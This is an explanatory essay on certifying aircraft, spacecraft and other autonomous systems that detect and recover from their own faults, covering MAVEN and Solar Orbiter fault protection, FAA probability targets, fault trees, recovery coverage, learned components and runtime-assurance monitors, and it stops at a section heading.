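# Certifying systems that detect and recover from their own faults without a human operator

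## Faults, recovery and what a certificate claims

A self-recovering system detects its own faults and then restores its service, or safely reduces it, without human intervention. Spacecraft have had to work like this for decades, because radio signals take minutes to reach another planet and do not reach its far side at all. Pilotless aircraft, driverless cars and software agents now need the same ability while operating close to people. Before such a system enters service, somebody has to judge whether its recovery will work, including for faults nobody has anticipated. This judgement, which aviation calls certification, is difficult because all the evidence has to be gathered before the fault occurs.

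### A spacecraft loses its gyroscopes

MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that reached Mars in 2014, carried two identical inertial measurement units (IMUs), which measure how fast the spacecraft is rotating. The onboard computer used these measurements to work out the spacecraft's attitude, or which way it was facing, so that it could point the antenna and solar panels. On 22 February 2022, according to NASA (2022), controllers lost contact after a routine power cycle of the primary unit, IMU-1. Telemetry later showed that the computer had been unable to determine attitude from either unit, even after rebooting. After trying to fix IMU-1 for about 78 minutes, the spacecraft switched to its backup computer, which it had never used before, and got accurate readings from IMU-2. It then entered safe mode, in which it stopped all planned activity and waited for instructions.

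Engineers call this chain fault detection, isolation and recovery, or FDIR. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, isolation is locating the fault, and recovery is restoring the service or safely reducing it. MAVEN's isolation was crude, because the onboard logic worked down a short list of actions until one produced a usable reading. People on Earth diagnosed the fault later.

Crude fault isolation is often good enough. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gives the example of jet engines, which can go wrong in many ways but allow only four responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher. In flight, a diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to choose among those four.

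*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines "fault", "error" and "failure", which ordinary speech treats as synonyms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. On MAVEN, the fault was whatever had gone wrong in or around IMU-1, the error was the missing attitude in the computer, and the failure was the loss of science and of radio relay for the Mars rovers, which lasted until 28 May.

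A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never affect the system's external behaviour. FDIR tries to catch an error before it causes a failure, or at least before it causes a serious failure. Safe mode is itself a degraded mode. It interrupts the mission's science, and designers accept this reduced service to avoid losing the spacecraft.

Under the 2004 definitions, a service can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters for certification because software that meets its specification exactly can still fail.

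### Limits and residuals

The simplest detector is a limit check, which compares a measured value with fixed bounds and raises an alarm when the value falls outside them. In *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, Bajwa advises designers at NASA to set at least two bands for each variable, yellow and red.

Metis, a telescope on the European spacecraft Solar Orbiter that photographs the Sun's outer atmosphere, has graded limits on the angle between its line of sight and the centre of the Sun. These limits vary with distance from the Sun. According to *Metis* (2019), science may continue below the first limit. Between the first and second limits, the instrument sends no science data, though one detector can stay on to keep the pointing monitor running. Past the second limit, the instrument goes into a safe state (a condition that a system can enter and hold without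 harm) and its door in the heat shield closes.

Limit checks have an obvious hole, which is that a wrong value inside the bounds passes. A gyroscope stuck at zero looks perfectly healthy, even on a spacecraft that ought to be turning. The second basic method closes part of the hole by comparing each measurement with a prediction. The difference is the residual,

r = measured value − predicted value,

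and the alarm sounds when the size of r exceeds a threshold. The prediction can come from a mathematical model of the vehicle or from another sensor. The rotation rate worked out from successive star sightings, for instance, gives a check on the gyroscope. The method is only as good as the prediction, and a model that runs on stale or wrong data will produce wrong residuals. Schulte and Spencer (2017), in *State Machine Fault Protection for Autonomous Proximity Operations*, give a similar warning about onboard models of a vehicle's state, and they describe fixed rules on measured values as the industry's usual practice.

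The choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed faults. For example, a healthy gyroscope's residual might be normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, and a fault might shift the reading by 0.4. The computer checks once a second, or 86,400 times a day.

| Threshold (degrees per second) | False alarms per day from a healthy sensor | Share of faulty readings missed |
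|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 233 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 (one in 20 days) | 84% |

None of these options is attractive. The usual remedy is persistence, which means the computer acts only when several readings in a row cross the threshold. If it waits for three successive readings beyond 0.3, false alarms drop to about one every 19 months. But the average delay before it registers a fault rises from just over one second to just over four, and a fault that lasts only two seconds will almost never register. These figures also depend on the noise in one reading being independent of the noise in the next. Real noise can come in bursts, and persistence then helps less.

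False alarms do damage when the response is to shut the mission down. Bajwa reports that the Kepler space telescope went into safe mode several times because of false positives from sensor noise. Delayed responses also do damage, and how much depends on the vehicle. At its closest to the Sun, Solar Orbiter receives about 13 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which only its heat shield can withstand. Its designers therefore required that after any single failure the craft never point more than 6.5 degrees away from the Sun, and never stay more than 2.3 degrees off for longer than 50 seconds. Within those limits, the system can wait for a fault to persist for four seconds before responding, but not for a minute.

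Some faults are best left without a response. Bajwa includes very improbable and very mild faults in this group. Rushby argues for restraint more generally, because local fixes add complication, may not work, and are sometimes more hazardous than the fault.

### Layers of recovery

The European Space Agency's Solar Orbiter, launched in February 2020, has to survive for up to 76 days without contact when the Sun is between it and the Earth. Its fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) system has five levels and is designed to resolve each problem at the lowest level that can deal with it.

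| Level | What reacts | Recovery action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unit or instrument itself | Corrects the problem internally, with no action by the central software |
| 2 | Central software | Reconfigures the subsystem or switches to a redundant unit |
| 3 | Central software, through the computer's reconfiguration module | Reboots the processor, or switches to the redundant processor and survival mode |
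| 4 | The reconfiguration module, on an alarm from the hardware | Switches to the redundant processor and survival mode |
| 5 | Controllers on the ground | Run recovery procedures and resume normal operations |

The computer keeps a health record for every unit. When a unit malfunctions, the software lowers its recorded health in steps before declaring it failed, which leaves time to try milder remedies. A reconfiguration will not select a unit that has already failed.

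In survival mode, the spacecraft first uses its thrusters to stop any tumbling and turn its shield to the Sun. Reaction wheels, which turn the craft without using fuel, then take over, and the craft next tries to regain full attitude control and a radio link to Earth. If that fails, it rotates about the line to the Sun once every two and a half hours or so, so that one antenna sweeps past the Earth and controllers can pick up a signal.

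If alarms keep coming, real or false, the spacecraft enters a last-chance configuration. The computer generally selects the backup units, switches off everything inessential, uses defaults in place of nearly all its stored settings, and disables the FDIR itself. It disables the FDIR because, after repeated triggers, the fault could as easily be in the recovery logic as anywhere else on board, and a craft that stays in a known state is easier for people to rescue.

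The scheme's stated scope is single failures, and several failures in separate units if they occur far enough apart in time. The designers did not build it for two failures in the same unit or chain, or for failures in different units that occur close together.

Reaching a safe state does not guarantee staying in it, because a spacecraft in safe mode still needs power and a tolerable attitude. MAVEN passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025 with every subsystem normal and never resumed contact. CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026) reports that fragments of recorded signal showed it turning at 2.7 revolutions a minute, and that commands sent blind to restart its computer did not work. The spacecraft was in safe mode at the time, according to Engadget's *NASA's Mars MAVEN probe is dead* (2026). The review board concluded that the rotation had drained the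 batteries and so cut power to the radio, as quoted in Live Science's *'In an unrecoverable state'* (2026). In June 2026 NASA still did not know the root cause, so it is unclear whether the recovery logic failed or the problem was one it could not have corrected.

### Why an aircraft cannot just stop

Solar Orbiter's designers distinguish two kinds of response to a fault. In a fail-operational response, the spacecraft continues its planned work during and after the fault, typically on a redundant unit. In a fail-safe response, it stops that work and enters a safe state. The designers prefer fail-operational responses as long as they are safe, and reserve fail-safe responses for major problems such as a serious computer failure or low voltage on the main power supply.

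A spacecraft in a quiet orbit can usually stop working safely, and a car often can too if it can get off the road. In an opinion essay, *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) point out that an aircraft lacks this option because landing is not simple, and many of the new electric aircraft that can hover do so too inefficiently to wait in the air. The nearest an aircraft has to a safe state is being on the ground, which it can reach only by a controlled flight to somewhere suitable. Control, navigation and power all have to keep working after the fault throughout that flight. An aircraft's recovery therefore has to be fail-operational for at least part of the way, even when the aim is to abandon the journey.

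Rivera and Dietrich want designs that detect when they are degraded and switch to a simpler way of flying. In their example, a camera system can no longer confirm that a patch of rough ground is fit to land on, so a backup takes the aircraft to a known helipad or runway using instruments and navigation aids. They favour an arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex function and can take over from it.

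Schulte and Spencer studied a proposed mission in which an orbiter would catch a canister of Martian rock in orbit around Mars, without ground control for roughly the last 100 metres. A fault response that makes sense at 100 metres may be wrong at 5 metres, because by then the orbiter could hit the canister.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Rushby defines certification as a judgement that the risk of harm from using a particular system in a particular setting is acceptable. The judgement rests on claims, evidence and an argument. The claims specify which consequences count and how much risk of each is acceptable (for an airliner, as a permitted probability for each grade of severity). The evidence is the results of analyses, reviews and tests. The argument is the reasoning meant to show that the evidence establishes the claims.

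Approval by standards relies almost entirely on evidence. The developer follows a prescribed process and produces prescribed results, and the authority checks that those results exist. For airborne software the main standard is DO-178C, successor to the DO-178B that Rushby discusses. It grades software from level A, where failure threatens the flight, down to level E, which includes software for entertainment consoles. Under DO-178B's level A, the developer must run tests showing, among other things, that each condition in each of the program's decisions can change that decision's outcome on its own. Rushby asks what this testing is evidence for. It might show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the program contains nothing unintended, but the standard doesn't specify which. He also cites critics who say DO-178B addresses whether software matches its requirements,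 not whether the aircraft is safe.

In a safety case, the developer explicitly states the claims and argument for why the system is acceptably safe in a particular use, attaches the evidence, and submits it all to the authority or a third party acting for the authority. The practice began in Britain after inquiries into petrochemical disasters.

The choice between following a standard and making an explicit safety argument depends mainly on how much past experience there is. Where technology changes slowly, a standard condenses decades of experience, and Rushby grants that following it can be very effective. Where a system is unlike anything the standard was written for, compliance may prove little, and an explicit argument at least makes the gaps visible. But judging an unfamiliar argument is harder for the authority's staff than confirming that the prescribed documents exist. In practice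 the two approaches overlap. The upper levels of aircraft safety assessment, where engineers trace hazards down to subsystems, already look much like a safety case.

Rushby proposes writing the argument, where possible, as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A claim about recovery can usefully be stated as a theorem of the form "under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system S satisfies the requirement R". For Solar Orbiter, R would include the rule that the craft never points more than 6.5 degrees from the Sun, S would be the craft with its five levels of fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), and the assumptions would include that two failures do not occur close together. If they do, the theorem no longer guarantees R, however well the engineers tested S. Rushby expects most failures of certified software to come from violated assumptions of this sort. He cites a Boeing 777 sensor unit that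 restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart logic allowed for at most one.

The certificate also applies to only one version of the system. Rivera and Dietrich note that any change to aircraft software requires a new certification before use, which is awkward for developers who want to keep improving a system by retraining it.

### The operator and the unlisted fault

Until now, a person has been the last resort when an assumption fails. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, which a system achieves by its own means, from repair, which involves an outside agent. They add that repair can also be treated as fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the people who do the repairs. Under this broader definition, the system that survived in February 2022 included both MAVEN and its engineers.

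Engineers did a large share of the recovery work. They had already begun writing an "all-stellar" mode, which finds the craft's attitude from the stars without any IMU, because IMU-1 had shown anomalies and IMU-2 was wearing out. They had planned to have it running by October, but IMU-1 was now useless and IMU-2 was unlikely to last that long. They finished the software by 19 April, uploaded it, immediately switched IMU-2 off to preserve its remaining life, and then tested the new mode in flight. The head of the spacecraft team at Lockheed Martin, which built MAVEN, said that the spacecraft had performed as designed in a situation "no one initially anticipated". The onboard logic did keep the craft in a safe state, as designed, but engineers had to develop the way out of it.

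A month after the Cassini spacecraft launched for Saturn, a regulator leaked badly when the propellant system was pressurized for the first time. Engineers had to redesign the spacecraft's fault protection during the flight.

Aviation has relied on the operator more directly, since autopilots have traditionally handed control back to the pilots when something fails. Rivera and Dietrich think this is a weak safeguard, because people are not always reliable backups and their training goes stale. They may be right, but without a pilot, the machine must do whatever the pilot would have done about an unforeseen fault, or the certifier must accept that nobody will do it.

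How much work remains depends on the kind of failures the system faces. An enumerable failure space is a set of possible failures that engineers can list in advance, each tied to a tested response. Schulte and Spencer began to build such a list for the canister-catching mission. With specialists from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, they drew up a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through "and" and "or" branches to the root causes. They identified more than 50 root causes specific to the rendezvous and capture, then began assigning detection methods and responses to a selected subset. The task is finite, though most of the testing still lay ahead because this was early work on a mission concept.

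An open failure space is one that nobody can fully list in advance, because it includes novel situations, combinations of faults, and design mistakes. MAVEN's trouble in February 2022 is an example. Engineers knew that each IMU was ageing, but had not expected both to be unreadable from the main computer on the same day.

Once an unanticipated failure has occurred, it can be added to the list of faults a system is designed to handle. In a later year, MAVEN entered safe mode on 16 February with another IMU problem, and NASA reported it out of safe mode the next day, running in all-stellar mode. Recovery took a day instead of the earlier three months because the response was already on board.

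A short list of responses can sometimes cover an open-ended set of causes. Solar Orbiter's most urgent monitors react to the angle between the spacecraft and the Sun, whatever caused it, and the response is always to turn the heat shield back toward the Sun. A fault that no engineer imagined will still trigger them if it turns the spacecraft too far from its correct orientation. For such faults, the certifier needs to be convinced that anything dangerous will show up in a monitored quantity soon enough, and that it will not also have disabled the sensors, thrusters or computer that the response needs. Even a long list of faults that the system has already survived does not establish either point.

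## Analysis before use: listing failures and estimating their probability

Long before an aircraft flies, its designers list what could go wrong, judge how bad each outcome would be, and estimate how often it will happen. Certifiers start from this list. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes the current detailed procedure for large passenger aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The document is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method.

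The example here is a hypothetical air taxi that carries passengers but no pilot. Two identical flight computers control its attitude, and either can do so alone. Onboard logic is supposed to detect when one of them malfunctions and stop it from controlling the aircraft.

### Grading the effects

The first step, functional hazard assessment, examines the aircraft's functions rather than its parts. Engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly. For the air taxi's attitude control, the entries would include complete loss of control, wrong commands that no onboard system detects, and the loss of one computer while the other keeps working. Each entry is a failure condition, meaning an effect on the whole vehicle. Engineers grade its severity, considering the phase of flight and the weather. The more severe the effect, the lower the probability the FAA permits.

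| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Of the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Of the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Of the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
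| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Of the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The target therefore depends on a guess about the number of conditions. An aircraft with a thousand, each exactly on target, would exceed the overall limit tenfold.

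In addition to setting a probability limit, the FAA forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. It makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but applicants can't use probabilities to argue for that exception. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion for a condition that experience indicates can occur.

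The FAA does not think anyone can yet estimate the probability of crew error. The analyst may therefore assume that the crew responds correctly to a warning, provided they can recognize it and the response does not overload them. This makes the pilot, in the analysis, a backup that always works. The air taxi's designers have to replace that backup with equipment, which the analyst cannot assume will always work.

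### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis works upward from the parts. Engineers list the ways each component can fail. For each failure, they record its effect on the component's unit and on the aircraft, how often it happens, and whether anything on board would detect it. (A part's failure is a fault in the system that contains it.) A rotation sensor might give no output, a drifting output, or an output stuck at zero. A missing output is easy to detect, but one stuck at zero passes a simple limit check. The analysis therefore also helps engineers find latent faults, which nothing reveals when they occur.

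The FAA regards analyzing the possible failures of every element in a modern microchip as infeasible, so engineers often list the ways a whole unit's function can fail instead. They can make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as that every failure of the unit produces the effect they are worried about.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event at the top down to its possible causes. For the air taxi, the top event is loss of attitude control. It happens if both computers fail, if one fails and the logic does not shut it out, or if something disables both at once. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes that must occur together, provided they are independent, and adds the probabilities when any one cause is enough. Adding is accurate when all the probabilities are small.

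The smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event are called minimal cut sets. If a catastrophic event has a minimal cut set with only one member, the design breaks the rule against single failures, and the analyst can stop before calculating any probabilities.

Latent faults need extra care here, because their probability builds up until somebody checks. The FAA works an example with flights of 2.5 hours. One fault, obvious when it occurs, has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The other is latent, with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The probability of the pair is

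(10⁻⁷ × 2.5) × (4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = 10⁻⁹

per flight, which is good enough for a catastrophic condition. The FAA still rejects the design, because the latent fault alone reaches a probability of 0.004 and the limit for such a fault is 0.001. A check every 250 hours would meet the limit. Backup equipment is especially exposed to this problem because it spends most of its life idle, like the backup computer that MAVEN had never used before it needed it.

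Fault trees also handle sequences badly, and a recovery is often a sequence, such as rebooting, switching units and then entering a reduced mode. Analysts can instead use a Markov model, which represents the system as a set of states with a rate for each move between them. The model soon becomes unwieldy as states are added, and the FAA recommends it only where a fault tree is hard to use.

### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

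A hardware part has a failure rate because parts of the same type break at a fairly steady frequency across a fleet. Software does not wear out. A design mistake is in every copy from the first day, and the program does the same wrong thing whenever it receives the same inputs in the same internal state. The frequency of these errors depends on how often the aircraft encounters those inputs. The designers do not know which inputs those are, because they would have corrected the program if they did.

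Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple system by testing every case. The FAA notes that in a complex system, they may be unable to determine all the states or run that many tests. No practical amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, either. Authorities therefore ask for development assurance, which is evidence that the developer worked carefully enough to find and correct mistakes. DO-178C's levels, A to E, correspond to the five classes of severity, with A for catastrophic failures. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

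In its reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained that for mistakes made in development, it translates the target "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. Airbus had objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective. Under either view, a level doesn't give analysts a probability to use in a fault tree.

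Standard practice leaves mistakes in conventional software out of the fault tree, which has the same effect on the calculated probability of failure as assuming there are none. The omission matters more for a self-recovering system than for most, because much of the logic that detects and responds to faults is software. The calculated probability covers hardware failures, while the software is certified on the basis that it was developed carefully.

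### How good the recovery has to be

Coverage is the probability that, given a fault, the system detects it and recovers correctly. Suppose each of the air taxi's two computers fails with probability p = 0.001 on any flight, independently of the other. Both then fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Duplication makes the system a thousand times less likely to fail than a single computer only if recovery always works. If the recovery logic mishandles a single fault, passengers can die even though the other computer still works.

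With coverage c, the probability of losing control on a flight is approximately

P ≈ p² + 2p(1 − c).

The first term is the chance that both computers fail. The second is the chance that one of them fails and the system does not recover. If recovery works for 99% of single faults, the second term is 2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, which is twenty times the first.

| Coverage | Both computers fail | One fails, no recovery | Total |
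|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.000201 |
| 99% | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.000021 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| 99.95% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| 99.99% | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000012 |

The factor of 2 is there because a fault in either computer can cause the harm, for instance when both send commands and the logic fails to block the faulty one. If the second computer were an idle spare, only the active one's faults would count and the second term would halve, but at 99% coverage it would still be ten times the first.

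When most of the risk comes from the recovery logic, spending money on the computers does little to reduce it. Halving each computer's failure probability, p, would cut the risk to a quarter if recovery were perfect, but only to roughly half at 99% coverage. Adding a third computer increases the risk. Three computers have about a 0.003 chance of a single fault per flight, and if the logic still mishandles 1% of those faults, the risk is 0.00003, compared with 0.000021 for two computers.

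The catastrophic target is much harder to meet. Suppose the designers buy two computers that each fail once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well below the target. But coverage has to reach 99.995%, or one failed recovery in 20,000 faults, to keep the chance of a mishandled single fault down to one in a billion per hour.

A recovery can fail because the monitor itself has broken. This is an ordinary hardware fault with a failure rate, so analysts can include it in the fault tree. If a failure would be catastrophic without its warning, the FAA requires the combination of the failure and the lost warning to be extremely improbable.

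The monitor can also work as designed and still miss the fault. In the FAA's example, an intermittent short circuit in the path of the monitored signal can defeat the monitor. A gap like this has no failure rate because it is there on every flight. The rule against single failures also forbids such a gap if the consequence is catastrophic, so designers have to close every one they know about. Apart from broken monitors, the remaining 1 − c therefore consists of gaps they haven't found.

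### How the list grows, and how analysts cut it

Faults also combine. If an aircraft has n components with m failure modes each, the number of ways in which k different components can fail together is

C(n, k) × mᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of n. With 200 components and 5 failure modes each, there are 1,000 single faults, 497,500 pairs and about 164 million triples. An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would need about four working years, and the triples would take nearly 1,400. This count ignores the order in which the faults occur and the phase of flight, either of which can change the outcome.

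With a fault tree, analysts don't have to work through such a list line by line, because they start from a bad outcome and follow only the combinations of failures that lead to it. They can shorten the list further by leaving out combinations that are improbable enough. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the predecessor of the current circular, told designers to assume further failures after the first unless the combination was extremely improbable.

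Suppose each of the 1,000 faults has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on a one-hour flight, and the faults are independent. Any particular triple then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and the probabilities of all 166 million triples add up to less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under this rule, analysts could ignore every triple, even if all of them were catastrophic. Pairs need more analysis. Each has a probability of only 10⁻¹², but together they come to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a thousand catastrophic pairs would use up the whole one-in-a-billion allowance for one failure condition.

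A latent fault makes a combined failure more likely. If a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each hour can persist unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the probability that it is present by the end is about one in a thousand. The probability of this fault combining with an ordinary one then reaches 10⁻⁹ from that pair alone.

### Common causes

Multiplying these probabilities assumes that one fault does not make another more likely, but the air taxi's two computers may share a power supply, a cooling duct, a mechanic and a program. Suppose one in a hundred of the faults that disable a computer has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both on a flight is then about 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, ten times the figure from multiplication. Better coverage does not reduce this risk, because no working computer is left to switch to.

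The FAA puts the burden of proof on the applicant. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. It describes three studies for checking independence:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft area by area, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours or that a mechanic could easily install wrongly.
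- Particular risk analysis takes outside events such as fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and follows each through everything it could affect.
- Common mode analysis looks for shared weaknesses in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance.

These studies sometimes reveal failures that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. Protective equipment can itself be a common cause of failure, and the FAA's list of examples includes overheating protection that disconnects several units at once. A recovery system warrants the same scrutiny because it can usually switch off everything it protects.

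Shared software is the hardest case because two copies of one program, given the same inputs in the same state, make the same mistake at the same time, so duplication doesn't protect against it. Separately written programs help, but less than they would if their failures were independent, as the N-version programming experiment of the 1980s showed.

### The missing entries

Listing failures works best for hardware. Parts mostly wear out and break in ways engineers have seen before, and service records show how often they fail. A designer who finds a dangerous combination of failures in the analysis can remove it before the aircraft flies. The method also has a long record. The FAA has kept the numbers derived for Concorde because it judges that safety in service has been acceptable.

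The method works even for complicated machinery if the possible effects are few. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An engineer can deal with these without listing everything that might cause them, much as Solar Orbiter's designers could protect it from the Sun without listing every reason it might turn.

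I would be cautious about carrying this record over to the air taxi, however.

 
Aircraft with pilots built it up, and the analyses behind it gave credit for what those pilots would do.

No step in the procedure can show that the list of failures is complete. The FAA relies on experienced engineering judgement for the hazard assessment, and warns that an analysis of failure modes typically identifies only the dominant ones. Leaving out a cause can only lower the calculated probability of the event at the top of the fault tree, and pessimistic failure rates for the listed causes may not compensate for the omission.

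Faults missing from the list also reduce coverage. Suppose the air taxi recovers from every listed fault, but 2% of the faults that occur in service are unlisted, and it recovers from half of those. Real coverage is then 99%, however many listed faults the designers have tested, and the risk is the 0.000021 calculated earlier.

Design mistakes are especially hard to list because designers correct the ones they know about. The fault-handling logic itself can contain such mistakes, as it did in the in-flight upsets of a Boeing 777 in 2005 and an Airbus A330 in 2008.

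Perception errors raise a different difficulty because they can occur when nothing on board is broken, as when low sun hides an obstacle from a working camera and computer. Engineers therefore try to list conditions in the outside world and to define an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which they want approval for the system to operate. Experts usually write this description early in development, and it is often incomplete, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes deriving the domain from recorded data instead, which can capture relationships between conditions that experts miss. Conditions far from any in the data then fall outside the domain, and the system still needs a way to detect when it has left the domain.

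EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that no standard method exists for showing this. They study VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system under development that tells pilots when to climb or descend. Splitting the relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60 gives about 6.1 million combinations from only four variables. Their method cuts this space by roughly 60% by removing combinations that are impossible or not critical. It also lists the combinations still untested, which helps engineers work through the gaps. But a single data point is enough to count a combination as covered, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge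 that coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour.

### A safety target for a learned component

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on examples, and its developers expect it to be wrong sometimes. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, anticipates that authorities will require both an assurance level and a numerical target for such components. His 2025 paper shows how to derive a neural network's permitted error rate from an aircraft's safety target.

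A trained network that no longer learns produces the same output for the same input every time, so its mistakes are not random in the way that hardware faults are. Pai instead treats the inputs as random and defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. This probability therefore applies to a particular environment, and it can change with the mix of inputs even if the network stays the same.

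His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera supplies images, a network looks for the sign in each one, and a simple rule combines the results from 12 images. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The hazard assessment grades a missing or false warning as minor, because the pilots are also looking out for signs. The permitted probability is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
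2. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. After an adjustment for the number of signs on a flight, the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.
3. The rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the component fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
4. If each image has the same miss probability q, independently of the others, the component fails with probability

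P = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12.

This equals the target when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. He also calculates that 26,393 test images would be needed to estimate the network's error rate to within 0.012, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger discrepancy. This assumes the images are independent and represent the conditions of use.

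Unlike existing guidance, the method gives developers a measurable requirement that they can trace to a safety target. However, the example assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes misses in different images are independent. Twelve successive images of one sign have the same light, the same dirt on the lens and nearly the same view. Suppose a network finds nine out of ten signs in every image, but misses the tenth in all 12 because of glare. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. The formula can make even the target for catastrophic failures look easy to meet, since a miss rate of 2% per image would give a calculated failure probability of about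 one in a billion per sign.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He defends assuming independence when setting requirements but rules it out when verifying them, since a thousand frames of the same sign do not count as a thousand independent tests. Developers therefore have to test with realistic sequences and check the miss rate per taxi operation as well as per image.

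## Proof: monitors that bound what an unverified system can do

Testing can estimate how often a learned component will fail, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will make it fail. Runtime assurance, which Rivera and Dietrich favour for aircraft, assumes that such failures will happen. Designers leave the complex function unverified and add a simple monitor that can hand control to a simple recovery function. The monitor checks, many times a minute or a second, whether the vehicle is about to leave the region from which it can recover. If engineers can prove that the monitor will act in time and that the recovery function will then work, the proof covers every fault in the complex function, including faults missing from a failure analysis.

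### Recovery without a diagnosis

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, and the pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce run time assurance.

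Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path meets the terrain, with a safety buffer added, the system starts the manoeuvre. It could not detect that the pilot was unconscious, but it did not need to. It would have responded the same way if the pilot had been distracted or disoriented. Solar Orbiter similarly turns its shield back to the Sun regardless of what caused it to turn away.

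The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the general design, called the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. The complex function does the job well, but nobody has verified it to the required standard. (On the F-16, the complex function was the pilot.) The monitor compares the vehicle's state with a limit, the decision logic chooses which function controls the vehicle, and the recovery function does something simpler that engineers have verified. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller is highly optimized, and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the flight limits of that simpler design.

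The monitor and recovery function have to be simple because proving software correct takes so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Proving all of a self-driving car's software correct this way would not be feasible, and for its neural networks it may be impossible with any amount of work.

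Designers also have to decide when to return control to the complex function. Some systems do so as soon as the vehicle is back inside the limit, which can make control switch rapidly back and forth between the two functions. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Instead of switching, a system can alter the complex function's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. This is smoother, but it takes more computation and the software to be verified is more complicated.

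### What the drone standard asks for

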